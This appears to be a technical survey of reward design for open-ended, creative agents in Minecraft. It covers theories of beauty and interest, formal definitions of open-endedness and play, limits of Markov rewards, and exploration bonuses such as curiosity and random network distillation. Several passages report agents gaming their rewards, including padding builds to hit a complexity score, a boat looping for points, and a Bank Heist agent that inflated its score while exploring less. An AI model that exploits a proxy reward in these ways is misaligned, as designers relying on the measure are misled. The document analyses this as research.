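Bellmann, Hoeschele and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for pitch sequence complexity are consistent with an inverted U-shape*, support the inverted U-shaped curve with evidence from 32 people and 12 budgerigars. Listeners could move to different spots to choose between silence and two of three kinds of sound: random tones, one pattern repeated throughout, or a pattern that changed after every four repetitions. The birds stayed for an average of 109 seconds with the changing patterns, 94 with the single pattern and 79 with the random tones, but stayed longest, 129 seconds, with silence. People's visits averaged 6.3, 5.5 and 6.1 seconds for the three sounds in the same order, so they only slightly preferred the changing patterns to random tones. Bellmann and colleagues suggest that middling complexity may attract listeners because it offers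 the most to learn.

The result also depends on what raters are asked. *Berlyne Revisited* describes a musical experiment in which ratings of beauty followed the inverted U, while pleasantness fell slightly with complexity and liking rose slightly. An agent trained on players' ratings of beauty may therefore behave differently from one trained on how much they like something.

Even if everyone did like medium complexity best, a reward based on complexity would be easy to exploit. An agent could replace some of the cube's stone with random blocks until the file size was right, and the result would be ugly.

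### Beauty as a short description

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) separates beauty from interest and defines both relative to an observer that stores everything it has seen and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Among comparable things, the most beautiful is the one the observer can describe in the fewest bits, given what it already knows. Something is interesting while the observer is still learning to describe it in fewer bits.

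This leads directly to an intrinsic reward:

$$r_{\text{int}}(t+1) = C(p_t, h) - C(p_{t+1}, h)$$

Here $h$ is everything the observer has seen up to step $t+1$. $C(p_t, h)$ is the number of bits the old compression program $p_t$ uses to encode $h$, and $C(p_{t+1}, h)$ is the number the improved program uses.

Suppose the agent needs 1,000 bits to store its history. It then discovers that the houses in a village share a floor plan, so it can store the plan once and list only the differences. The same history now takes 900 bits, and the agent receives a reward of 100. If it learns nothing at the next step, it receives 0, although the village is still just as beautiful.

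Pure noise gives no reward, because 1,000 bits of it still take 1,000 bits to store however long the agent studies them. A fully known pattern might take only 20 bits, but it took 20 bits before, so the reward is again 0. An agent that hides in a dark room to avoid surprise therefore gets no reward after the first few moments, and neither does one that stares at static.

Both programs must compress the same history. If the next day's experience adds 300 bits, the total rises from 900 to 1,200, and a designer who compared the totals would penalise the agent for gathering new experience.

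The quality of the compressor matters a great deal. Schmidhuber points out that the digits of π look random to a simple statistical learner, although a short program can produce all of them. A building based on an equally well-hidden rule would look like noise to an agent that could not find it. The designer must also choose whose compressor to use. A door may interest a newly trained agent in this sense because the agent is still learning how doors work, but a human player stopped learning from doors long ago.

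Schmidhuber sets aside beauty that comes from outside this process, as when someone loves a song because it recalls a first kiss. A player's fondness for the shack where they spent their first night would be another example. He illustrates the theory with music, jokes and drawings, and proposes experiments to test whether pleasure is greatest when predictions improve fastest. The theory is therefore a well-specified hypothesis about human taste, but it has less direct evidence than its wide use in AI might suggest.

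Research on mathematicians gives reason to doubt that any single quantity captures what makes something interesting. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) studied which theorems mathematicians single out, for example by listing them as main results in a large computer-checked library. A combination of features, such as the lengths of the statement and the proof, ranked a listed theorem above an unlisted one 78% of the time. The number of layers of earlier results beneath the theorem did so 73% of the time by itself.

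Gangloff also found that people who select theorems in different ways largely agree. One shared set of weights kept between 91% and 99% of the predictive power of weights fitted to each group. Viewers disagreed much more about abstract images. Gangloff cautions that agreement within one culture may only show that its members have learned to value the same things. A designer might therefore expect more agreement among members of one building community than among players in general.

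### Open-endedness as novelty that an observer can learn from

A single build can be beautiful or creative, while open-endedness depends on what an agent produces over time. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) defines a process as open-ended to an observer if, at any time, it will still produce something the observer will consider new. White noise could qualify if the observer treats every new pattern of dots as different.

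Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, exclude noise by requiring that the observer can also learn from what it sees. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be an agent's builds. An observer who has seen the first $t$ of them predicts a later one, number $T$, and $\ell(t,T)$ measures the error. The sequence is *novel* if

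$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words, suppose the observer stops learning at any point. Whichever later build we pick, there will be another one further on that this observer would find even harder to predict on average. The sequence is *learnable* if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

This means seeing more of the earlier builds always makes a later build easier to predict. A system is open-ended to an observer if its output meets both conditions.

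Hughes and colleagues test the definition on a television that shows static. The observer gradually learns the statistics of the static, and after that nothing becomes harder to predict, so the sequence is not novel. If someone keeps switching to a random channel, new things appear, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer's abilities and the length of time considered. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended to an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and already familiar to a superintelligent alien. Hughes and colleagues describe an agent called AdA, trained on a huge range of simulated tasks, whose behaviour stopped becoming more novel after about a month of training. They would call it open-ended over a month but not indefinitely.

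To apply the definition, a designer could ask players, or train a model, to predict an agent's next build. What counts as interesting depends on the error measure $\ell$. If $\ell$ compares only outlines, an agent that invents new interiors within the same outline will appear to repeat itself.

The learnability condition requires every extra observation to improve predictions, so real play is unlikely to meet it exactly. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version, which requires only that extra experience be unlikely to make predictions worse. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the two conditions but places many current AI systems on a continuum between fixed models and fully open-ended agents.

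Dull behaviour that few people would call open-ended play can also meet the formal conditions. Suppose an agent tosses a coin each day to decide whether to move a block one space east or west. The observer's best guess is that the block will stay where it is. After day 10, the expected squared error is 1 for day 11, 10 for day 20 and 20 for day 30, so later positions are always harder to predict. An observer who has watched until day 19 has an expected error of only 1 for day 20, so watching for longer always helps. In an endless world, the block therefore meets both conditions. Hughes and colleagues suggest subtracting an estimate of pure chance from the error, which would exclude the block. Even then, the definition has no separate test of value, so the designer has to build value into the error measure or judge it separately.

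### What makes an activity play

Writers on play focus more on how someone acts than on what they produce. In *Homo Ludens* (1938), the historian Johan Huizinga defines play as a free activity outside ordinary life, with its own rules and limits of time and place, from which the player seeks no material gain. That last condition would exclude someone who makes inventive Minecraft builds for a living.

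The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers could carry the ball to the hole, but they agree to use clubs. A Minecraft player might decide to build a castle without any stone. An agent trained on reward tends towards whatever earns the most, so it will avoid stone only if the designer builds that obstacle into the rules or the reward, or gives the agent a way to set obstacles for itself. Suits's definition covers games rather than play in general, so it leaves out activities such as wandering about to enjoy the view.

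The biologist Gordon Burghardt needed criteria for animals, which cannot explain what they are doing. In *The Genesis of Animal Play* (2005), he counted behaviour as play if it meets five conditions:

- It does not fully serve a practical function in the setting where it occurs.
- It is spontaneous or rewarding in itself.
- It differs from the serious version of the behaviour, for instance by being exaggerated or incomplete.
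- The animal repeats it, but not in a rigid form.
- It begins when the animal is well fed, healthy and free from stress.

A designer can check most of Burghardt's criteria from recordings. The racing boat that circled the lagoon for points fails the fourth, because it repeated almost the same movement each time. But an agent could meet the criteria by hopping around a field after a meal, without making anything new or beautiful.

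### Where the definitions disagree about the three builds

The table applies the definitions to an observer who knows Minecraft well and has not seen the house before.

| Definition | What the designer measures | Baseline | Cube | Jumble | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and value | Difference from earlier builds, and use or appeal | The agent's past, or human history | Not new | No value | Creative |
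| Birkhoff's ratio | Symmetry, balance and number of parts | None | Highest | Lowest | Between |
| Berlyne's curve | Complexity, such as file size | The average viewer | Low | Low | High |
| Short description | Bits needed to describe the build | What the observer knows | Most beautiful | Least beautiful | Between |
| Compression progress | Bits saved by learning | What the observer is still learning | None | None | Some |
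| Open-endedness | Prediction errors over a series | What the observer has seen | Needs a series | Needs a series | Needs a series |
| Play | How the agent behaved | The agent's situation | Needs a recording | Needs a recording | Needs a recording |

The sharpest disagreement is over the cube. It has the most order for its complexity and the shortest description, so two of the theories of beauty rank it above the house. An agent trained on either theory could fill the world with cubes. The jumble scores badly on measures that can judge a single build on its own, but it would score very well on a bonus for raw novelty or information. At 4 bits per cell, it takes about 4,000 bits to describe, far more than the house.

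Further differences appear if the agent builds the same house again. The copy is as useful and symmetrical as the original, and it may seem more beautiful on Schmidhuber's account because the observer now needs fewer bits to describe it. But it is no longer new to the agent and offers little more to learn, and a street of exact copies is not open-ended. Whether a player would like such a street depends on whether they want matching houses or invention.

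Novelty and value are the most practical pair of criteria for a designer who wants inventive building. The designer can measure novelty against the agent's own earlier builds and have human players judge value. Open-endedness can then describe the whole run. Assessing novelty and open-endedness requires a record of what the agent has built.

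## Checking whether a fixed reward can express the goal

An ordinary reward keeps no such record. It is *fixed* (technically, a stationary Markov reward), meaning that it depends only on the current state and action, through a rule that never changes. Most learning algorithms assume this kind of reward, so the designer should check whether one can express the goal, because for some open-ended goals none can.

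### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward. If a fixed reward could express every goal in this way, the designer would only have to find the right numbers.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, showed that a fixed reward cannot express every goal. They describe a goal as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the goal if all the acceptable policies tie for the highest return and every other policy earns less. Their smallest example of a goal that no such reward can express has two states and two actions.

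Suppose a Minecraft agent alternates between a north plot and a south plot, and rebuilds the house there in stone or wood at each visit. Let $a$ be the total discounted reward from always using stone in the north, and $b$ the total from always using wood there. The corresponding totals for the south are $c$ for stone and $d$ for wood.

| North plot | South plot | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | Stone | $a + c$ |
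| Stone | Wood | $a + d$ |
| Wood | Stone | $b + c$ |
| Wood | Wood | $b + d$ |

Suppose the designer accepts any policy that uses some stone, which excludes only the last row. The first two rows tie only if $c = d$, and the first and third tie only if $a = b$. If both hold, $b + d$ equals $a + c$, so building everything in wood is optimal too.

Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies can earn different amounts as long as each earns more than every unacceptable policy. If stone contributes 2 on each plot and wood contributes 1, the four returns are 4, 3, 3 and 2, which meets this standard. However, an agent that maximises this reward will use stone on both plots every time.

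A fixed reward can't meet even the looser standard if the designer wants the two houses to differ. The two mixed rows add up to $a + b + c + d$, as do the two uniform rows, so the mixed policies can't both beat the uniform ones.

The designer could still reward stone in the north and wood in the south. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that a fixed reward can make any single policy optimal, provided the policy always takes the same action in the same state. But then the agent only carries out a design that the designer has chosen.

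These failures also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, most with four states and three actions. Under nearly every condition they tried, they found some sets that no fixed reward could express. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the more often a fixed reward failed. This is discouraging for open-ended play, where a designer would accept many very different behaviours.

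They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It needs a complete description of the world and of the acceptable policies, so a designer could run it on a toy version of the problem but not on Minecraft. Success in one toy world may not carry over, because some goals have a suitable reward in each of several worlds but no single reward that works in all of them.

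### Occupancy and state entropy

*Occupancy* is the share of time that a policy spends in each state, or in each state and action. With discounting, earlier steps count for more:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Apart from that scaling, the expected return under a fixed reward is the reward for each state and action multiplied by its share of the time:

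$$J_\pi = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, d_\pi(s,a)$$

A designer who wants the agent to see the whole map evenly cares about the shape of the occupancy. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, measure this with *state entropy*:

$$H(d_\pi) = -\sum_s d_\pi(s)\ln d_\pi(s)$$

State entropy ranges from 0, if the agent spends all its time in one state, to $\ln n$, if it divides its time equally among $n$ states.

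Visiting states evenly is only a proxy for exploration. Viteri and colleagues describe an agent that does not know which of two worlds it is in. It can run a test to find out, or make a random move that leads to either of two final states with equal probability. Every policy that maximizes state entropy reaches those two states with equal probability, whichever world the agent is in. The agent therefore covers the states evenly but learns nothing about which world it is in.

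### Why a fixed reward can fail to produce even coverage

Suppose an agent starts each day in a hall between two rooms, picks one, and stays there until evening. If we count only the time in the rooms, the state entropy is 0 when the agent always picks the same room, about 0.33 when it splits its days 90–10, and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when it splits them evenly.

Now suppose a day in the left room earns $r_L$ and a day in the right room earns $r_R$. The average reward is

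$$p\,r_L + (1-p)\,r_R$$

This average is linear in $p$. If $r_L$ is larger, the agent does best to choose the left room every day, even if the rewards are 1.01 and 1. If the rewards are equal, every policy earns the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer an even split to always choosing the same room. A straight line cannot peak only in the middle, as the entropy curve does.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves the general result as Lemma 1. The lemma concerns goals that are curved functions of occupancy, such as state entropy. For some of these goals, in some worlds, no fixed reward has exactly the same best occupancies as the goal. This is because every fixed reward has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in a given state, whereas covering states evenly may require the agent to vary its action.

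The lemma does not apply to every world. If a door joined the two rooms, the agent could always follow the rule "go to the other room", and a fixed reward for using the door would produce an even split. The hall causes the difficulty because it looks the same every morning.

### A reward that changes with the agent's past

One solution is to recalculate the reward as the agent's past changes. Zahavy and colleagues treat this as a game between two players. One player sets the reward, and the other finds a policy that does well under it. For state entropy, a simple version runs as follows:

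1. Average the occupancies of all the policies so far.
2. Set the reward for each state to $-\ln \bar d(s)$, where $\bar d(s)$ is its average share of the time.
3. Train a new policy on that reward.
4. Add the new policy to the collection and repeat.

If nine of the first ten policies chose the left room, the reward is 0.11 for the left and 2.30 for the right. The next eight policies therefore go right, after which the collection is evenly split and both rooms are worth 0.69. The formula would give an infinite reward for a state that no policy has visited, so Hazan and colleagues, who had earlier developed a method of this kind, add a small constant inside the logarithm.

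Active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, leads to a similar reward. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026) shows that the active inference objective is also a curved function of how often the agent reaches each state. The slope of this function acts as an ordinary reward for the current policy. This reward combines the agent's preferences with a term that is larger for states the policy rarely reaches.

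However, only the collection of policies as a whole covers the rooms evenly. The newest policy still goes to the same room every day. Hazan and colleagues pick one policy from the collection at random at the start of a game and follow it to the end, so the agent uses only one room in any single game. The designer can instead combine the policies into one that tosses a coin each morning, but this requires estimating the average occupancy of every state.

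Training also takes longer. In the guarantees that Zahavy and colleagues give, halving the permitted error takes roughly 8 or 16 times as much experience, depending on how the reward is updated, compared with 4 times for an ordinary reward. For state entropy with 100 states and a permitted error of 0.1, the guarantee from Hazan and colleagues holds after about 25 million rounds, each of which trains a new policy. That many rounds are enough even in the worst case, and far fewer may be enough in practice.

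### Adding visit counts to the state

The designer can also let the agent see the record on which its reward depends. Suppose a hall leads to two rooms, and the agent earns $1/\sqrt{N}$ for its $N$th visit to a room. If the agent sees only that it is in the hall, choosing the same room earns 1 the first time and 0.71 the second, with no change in what it sees. If the state also includes the visit counts for both rooms, the reward for each state and action is fixed.

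The agent can then follow the fixed rule "go to the room with fewer visits". Over ten days, visiting each room five times earns 6.46 in total, while visiting one room ten times earns 5.02. Similarly, keeping a count for each design can distinguish the first glass tower, worth 1, from the fiftieth copy, worth 0.14.

In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023) tested this idea with several exploration bonuses. In mazes and a large three-dimensional map, agents that saw the counts generally covered more ground than agents that received the same bonus without seeing them. Networks with memory, which could in principle have learned to count, also did better when they received the counts directly.

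The gains were less consistent in DeepSea, where the agent must make a long run of correct moves to reach a reward. The comparison method trained separate policies for exploring and for scoring. In the largest version of DeepSea, the best agent with counts averaged 0.42, against 0.10 for the best agent trained with the comparison method. In one of the smaller versions, the comparison method scored higher, 0.95 to 0.78.

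The drawback is a much larger set of states. In a map of 100 cells, the agent's position has 100 possible values. If the state also records which cells the agent has visited, there are up to 100 × 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³². No agent could try them all, so its network has to treat similar records alike. Creus Castanyer and colleagues expected networks to be better at this than at following a reward that keeps changing, and most of their results support this.

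### Scoring a whole game

The most general solution is to give no reward until the game ends and then score the entire *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions in that game. The designer could score how evenly the agent used the map or how many different designs it built.

Rewarding the entropy of visits within each game can favour a different policy from rewarding the entropy of average occupancy over many games. Suppose each game lasts two days and the agent visits one of two rooms each day. An agent that chooses by coin toss covers both rooms equally over many games, so the entropy of its average occupancy is 0.69. But it visits the same room twice in half of its games, which gives those games an entropy of 0 and lowers the average entropy per game to 0.35. An agent that remembers the first day can choose the other room on the second, which gives an entropy of 0.69 in every game.

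Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) prove in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* that, if the aim is even coverage of states within each game, some policy that has memory and makes no random choices does at least as well as any policy without memory. In a three-state world with nine-step games, the policy with memory took an ideal route every time, while the best memoryless policy often failed to.

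If the reward scores a whole game, the state must include the game's full history. With two rooms and 20 days, there are already 2²⁰ possible histories, about a million. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) shows that this number grows exponentially with the length of the game. Finding the best policy with memory is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. In a game of 10,000 steps, the agent cannot tell from a single score at the end which steps earned it.

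The designer can save effort by keeping only part of the history. Mutti and colleagues suggest a window of recent states, a running record in which older visits gradually count for less, or a network with memory. In their three-state world, a window of two states was enough. In another small world, any window shorter than the whole game was worse than the full history.

Two papers support the idea that agents need memory and that compressing it may be possible. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers agents that make several attempts and receive credit only for the best one, like a builder judged only by its best house. A policy that ignores its earlier attempts can fall short by a constant factor, even if it knows which attempt it is on. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an ideal summary of the history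 works as well as the full history. For example, if the reward depends only on how many copies of each design the agent has built, it can be calculated from the counts without knowing the order in which the agent built them.

### Whether a richer state rescues the reward hypothesis

A defender of the reward hypothesis could reply that these examples only show that the designer left something out of the state. This is true of the two plots. If the state includes the other house's material, a reward of 1 for choosing a different material makes the houses differ. Minecraft also stores part of its history, because the agent's earlier buildings are still standing. A reward computed from the saved world can count the glass towers, although an agent could exploit it by demolishing a tower and rebuilding it.

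Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out when the reply succeeds. Let $u(h)$ be the value of a history $h$. The reward for a new step $x$ can simply be the change in value:

$$r(x; h) = u(h \cdot x) - u(h)$$

Here $h \cdot x$ is the history with the new step added. If $u$ counts the different designs an agent has built, the first glass tower earns 1 and every copy earns 0. The rewards add up to the value of the whole game, so the agent's aim matches the designer's. Bowling and colleagues call this solution trivial and note that it generally requires remembering the entire history.

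A reward that depends only on the latest step can express the designer's preferences only if they meet five conditions. Four come from standard expected utility theory. The fifth is, roughly, that adding the same step to the start of two possible futures may shrink the difference in value between them but may not reverse it. A preference for variety violates this condition, because the designer would rather see a wooden house than a stone one after a stone house, but the reverse after a wooden house. Including past builds in the state fixes this.

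Some goals can't be expressed even by a reward that depends on the full record of each game, because they concern the average over many games. One of the standard conditions, *independence*, implies that a coin toss between two equally good options is as good as either one. Suppose each game now lasts one day, and the designer wants an agent that visits both rooms equally often across many games. "Always left" and "always right" are equally bad, but tossing a coin between them in each game is ideal. The record of any one game shows only one room, so no reward based on that record can express the preference.

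Limits on average risk cause the same problem. Suppose the designer wants the most beautiful buildings possible, provided the agent dies in no more than 10% of games:

| Plan | Beauty | Deaths | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 20% | No |
| Modest | 4 | 10% | Yes |
| Half bold, half idle | 5 | 10% | Yes |
| Half modest, half idle | 2 | 5% | Yes |

A designer may prefer a modest plan to a bold one, but prefer the bold plan when each is mixed equally with an idle plan, in which the agent builds nothing and never dies. A reward can't produce both preferences, because mixing two plans equally with the same third plan never changes which has the higher expected reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) uses this kind of reversal to argue against the reward hypothesis. It accepts that a richer state can handle priorities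 that change with circumstances, such as caring more about food when hungry, but not requirements that lead to such reversals.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) still treats these results as the main account of what rewards can express. It also lists alternatives that can express more than a fixed reward, including explicit constraints, logical rules about the order of events, and small programs that compute rewards. Fixed rewards remain attractive because efficient planning and learning methods exist for them.

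The defender is therefore right that a fixed reward can express a goal about a single game, if there is enough memory. One such goal is building new and valuable things in one Minecraft world, where storing a list of past designs may be enough. To check whether a goal concerns more than a single game, the designer can imagine tossing a coin before each game to choose between two ways of playing that seem equally good. If tossing the coin seems better than always playing one way, as it might to someone who wants agents on a thousand servers to play differently, the designer needs a reward that changes with the agent's past, or one that applies to a whole set of behaviours.

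## Choosing a reward for exploration

Most exploration rewards depend on the agent's past, since a place stops being new once the agent has been there. The designer can base the reward on how often the agent has visited a place, how badly it predicts what it sees, or how fast it is learning. Another option, empowerment, rewards the agent for how much it can influence what happens next.

### Visit counts

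The simplest exploration reward is the visit bonus from the example of the hall and two rooms:

$$r_{\text{int}}(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

The bonus for visiting state $s$ is $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ counts the visits to $s$, including the current one. The fourth visit earns 0.5, the hundredth 0.1 and the ten-thousandth 0.01. The uncertainty of an average of $N$ measurements also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the bonus falls about as fast as the agent's uncertainty about the state's value. Some designers use $1/N$ instead, which shrinks much faster. Ten thousand visits to one state earn about 199 in total with the square root and less than 10 with $1/N$.

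Exact counts are of little use when the agent sees images. The same picture almost never appears twice in Minecraft, so nearly every count would be 1, and the agent could earn the full bonus by turning its head. One remedy is the *pseudo-count*, which Viteri and colleagues analyse in a version from 2016. A model estimates how probable each observation is, and the designer infers a count from how much that estimate rises once the model has seen the observation again. If the probability goes from $p$ to $p'$, the pseudo-count is

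$$\hat N = \frac{p\,(1-p')}{p'-p}$$

Suppose the model's probability for a desert scene rises from 2% to 3%. The pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.97 / 0.01, or 1.94, as if the agent had seen deserts about twice before. If the probability rises only to 2.01%, the pseudo-count is 196.

*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) added several exploration bonuses to the same learning algorithm and tuned each one on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare points and many traps. Pseudo-counts still did as well as newer bonuses, reaching 5,000 points within 200 million frames.

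A designer who runs the game can often count things the game already records, such as map cells, biomes or crafted items, instead of using images. The choice of what to count largely determines how the agent behaves. Counting cells produces an agent that walks, and counting crafted items produces one that gathers materials and makes things. Neither count depends on whether the agent does anything interesting with the places it reaches or the items it makes.

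### Prediction error

A designer can also train a network to predict what the agent will see next and reward the agent for the network's prediction error. Predictions are usually worst in places the agent has rarely visited, so the error measures novelty even when no image repeats.

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) describe a problem with rewarding an agent for errors in predicting every pixel. An agent watching leaves move in a breeze can never predict where each leaf will be, so it keeps earning reward for watching them. Pathak and colleagues argue that the agent should predict only what it can control or what can affect it.

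Their *curiosity module* has two networks. The first looks at two consecutive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. To do this it has to learn a set of features, $\phi$, that describe what actions change, and leaves do not help it guess. The second network takes the current features and the action, and predicts the next features. The reward is its error:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\left\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \right\rVert^2$$

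Here $\hat\phi$ is the prediction and $\eta$ scales the reward. With no other reward, an agent crossed a significant portion of the first level of Super Mario Bros. In Doom, another agent learned to walk along corridors instead of bumping into walls.

The features can also leave out things that matter to the designer. An agent might get no reward for walking up a hill to watch a sunset, because the agent and the sunset don't affect each other.

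### The 2018 study of curiosity alone

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran the largest early test of this idea in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward, and used the game scores only to evaluate the agents. The curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games when they used features like those of Pathak and colleagues, and in 70% when they used features from an untrained random network.

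In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on a large amount of parallel experience discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies eventually grew so long that the Atari emulator stopped working properly.

The agents also learned to avoid dying, though the reward included no explicit penalty for death. The researchers hid the end of each game from the learning algorithm, so it treated losing a life like any other change of scene. But dying took the agent away from unfamiliar scenes and back to the start, which it had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the brick patterns also become harder to predict as a game goes on, while a new game restores the familiar wall.

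Whether a reward for novelty discourages dying depends on where the agent restarts. Crafter creates a new world for each episode, so dying there could bring fresh terrain, and the reward might make death attractive. A Minecraft player usually returns to a familiar spot in the same world, which is closer to what happens in Atari games. But even in Atari games, Fickinger and colleagues later found that seeking novelty could get agents killed in Freeway and Space Invaders.

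Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often raised scores because game designers lead players through a series of new situations. A sandbox game like Minecraft guides players much less, so the Atari results may overstate how well curiosity alone would work there. Even on Atari, the curious agents did worse than random play in some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

### The noisy television

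The leaves in the breeze are an example of the *noisy television problem*, in which an agent rewarded for prediction error gets stuck in front of something random. Suppose an agent can visit either a new cave or a television with a single pixel. At each step, a coin toss makes the pixel black (0) or white (1). The agent's reward is its squared prediction error.

1. The cave is unfamiliar, so the first visit earns 1. The agent learns from what it sees, and each further visit earns half as much as the last.
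2. The best prediction for the pixel is 0.5. It is always wrong by 0.5, so the television earns 0.25 every time.
3. On the third visit, the cave also earns 0.25. From the fourth visit on, it earns 0.125 or less.
4. The agent now does best by watching the television indefinitely. Further training cannot help, because the coin tosses contain nothing to learn.

Burda and colleagues built a version of this in a nine-room maze, where agents could change the channel on a television. The television drastically slowed the agents' progress towards the goal, but with enough training they sometimes learned to reach it consistently.

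The noisy-television problem also arises in games without a television. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained an agent with prediction error as its reward in a version of Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeated the player's last action at random. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms because it could not predict which side of the boundary the next step would leave it on.

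*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes another trap in Bank Heist, where the player drives a getaway car through a maze. Every time the car leaves and re-enters the maze, the banks move to random places. A curious agent kept going in and out while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it could not predict. Its score rose because banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, but it covered much less of the maze. A designer who used the score to measure exploration would have wrongly concluded that the agent was exploring more. In Minecraft, a pen full of wandering chickens might have a similar effect.

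A bonus for rarely visited states can keep an agent watching a television that shows static, depending on how the designer defines a state. If the state is the agent's position, the bonus for standing in front of the screen soon fades, but if each image is a separate state, a large screen of static is new every time and the bonus does not fade.

### Random network distillation

*Random network distillation* replaces the prediction of the future with a puzzle that has a fixed answer. The designer creates a network $f$ with random weights and never trains it. A second network, $\hat f$, learns to copy its output on the images the agent has seen. The reward is the difference between them:

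$$r_{\text{int}} = \left\lVert \hat f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1}) \right\rVert^2$$

The copy matches the random network's output closely for familiar images and poorly for new ones. The random network always gives the same output for the same image, so chance events in the game do not by themselves keep the copy's error high.

In 2018, random network distillation became the first method to beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Burda and colleagues report a mean score of 8,152, compared with the human average of 4,753. The same learning algorithm scored 2,497 with no bonus and 400 with a bonus for error in predicting the next state. Agents trained with the new bonus but without the game's points still found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms.

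Once the agent had collected the points it knew how to get, the bonus also led it to jump back and forth over a moving skull or stand between laser gates. The researchers suggest that such moments stay unfamiliar because they are hard to reach. The agent also struggled with long-term plans. To finish the first level, it had to save two keys for the last two doors, but it usually used them on doors that were easier to find.

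A television with enough different pictures can still trap this agent. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with a photograph. Both random network distillation and the curiosity module of Pathak and colleagues were vulnerable to it. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) found the same weakness in a grid world where half the cells were noisy. The problem was less severe when the random network received only the agent's position, but late in training the agent still spent only 52.8% of its time in the half where there was something to learn.

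Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own remedy trains the predictor to estimate how noisy each outcome is and subtracts that estimate:

$$r_{\text{int}} = (s_{t+1} - \hat s_{t+1})^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma^2_{t+1}$$

For the one-pixel television with $\eta = 1$, the average reward becomes 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. In small grid worlds, a television the agent could switch on had almost no effect on exploration under this reward. However, the noise estimate may be wrong in unfamiliar places, where the designer most needs it. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), an agent covered an entire 256 × 256 grid that contained a noisy region. Its reward was computed using learned representations of how states follow one another in time.

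### Information gain and learning progress

Coin tosses are unpredictable, but watching them teaches the agent nothing. *Information gain* measures what the agent learns by comparing its beliefs before and after an observation:

$$\text{IG} = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid D)\,\log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid D)}{p(\theta)}$$

Each $\theta$ is a hypothesis about how the world works, $p(\theta)$ is the agent's belief in it before seeing the data $D$, and $p(\theta \mid D)$ is its belief afterward. Suppose an agent thinks a lever is equally likely to open a gate or do nothing. If one pull makes the agent certain which is true, the gain is 1 bit, and a second pull earns 0. If the first pull raises the agent's confidence in one hypothesis to only 90%, the gain is 0.53 bits.

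Suppose an agent is watching a television that shows coin tosses. Once it knows the coin is fair, it learns nothing from another toss, although every outcome still carries 1 bit of surprise. Viteri and colleagues show that rewards based on surprise can therefore lead an agent to keep watching randomness it already understands instead of learning something new, even when it gives nearly full weight to rewards in the distant future.

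Nobody can calculate the exact information gain for a large network, because each possible setting of the network is a hypothesis and there are too many to compare. A common substitute is to train several networks and reward the agent where their predictions disagree. For the television, the networks should all eventually predict 0.5, and the reward then disappears. Running several networks takes a lot of computation, and they may take a long time to agree. Information gain also ignores whether a player would care about what the agent learns, so an agent could keep earning it by memorising the position of every stone.

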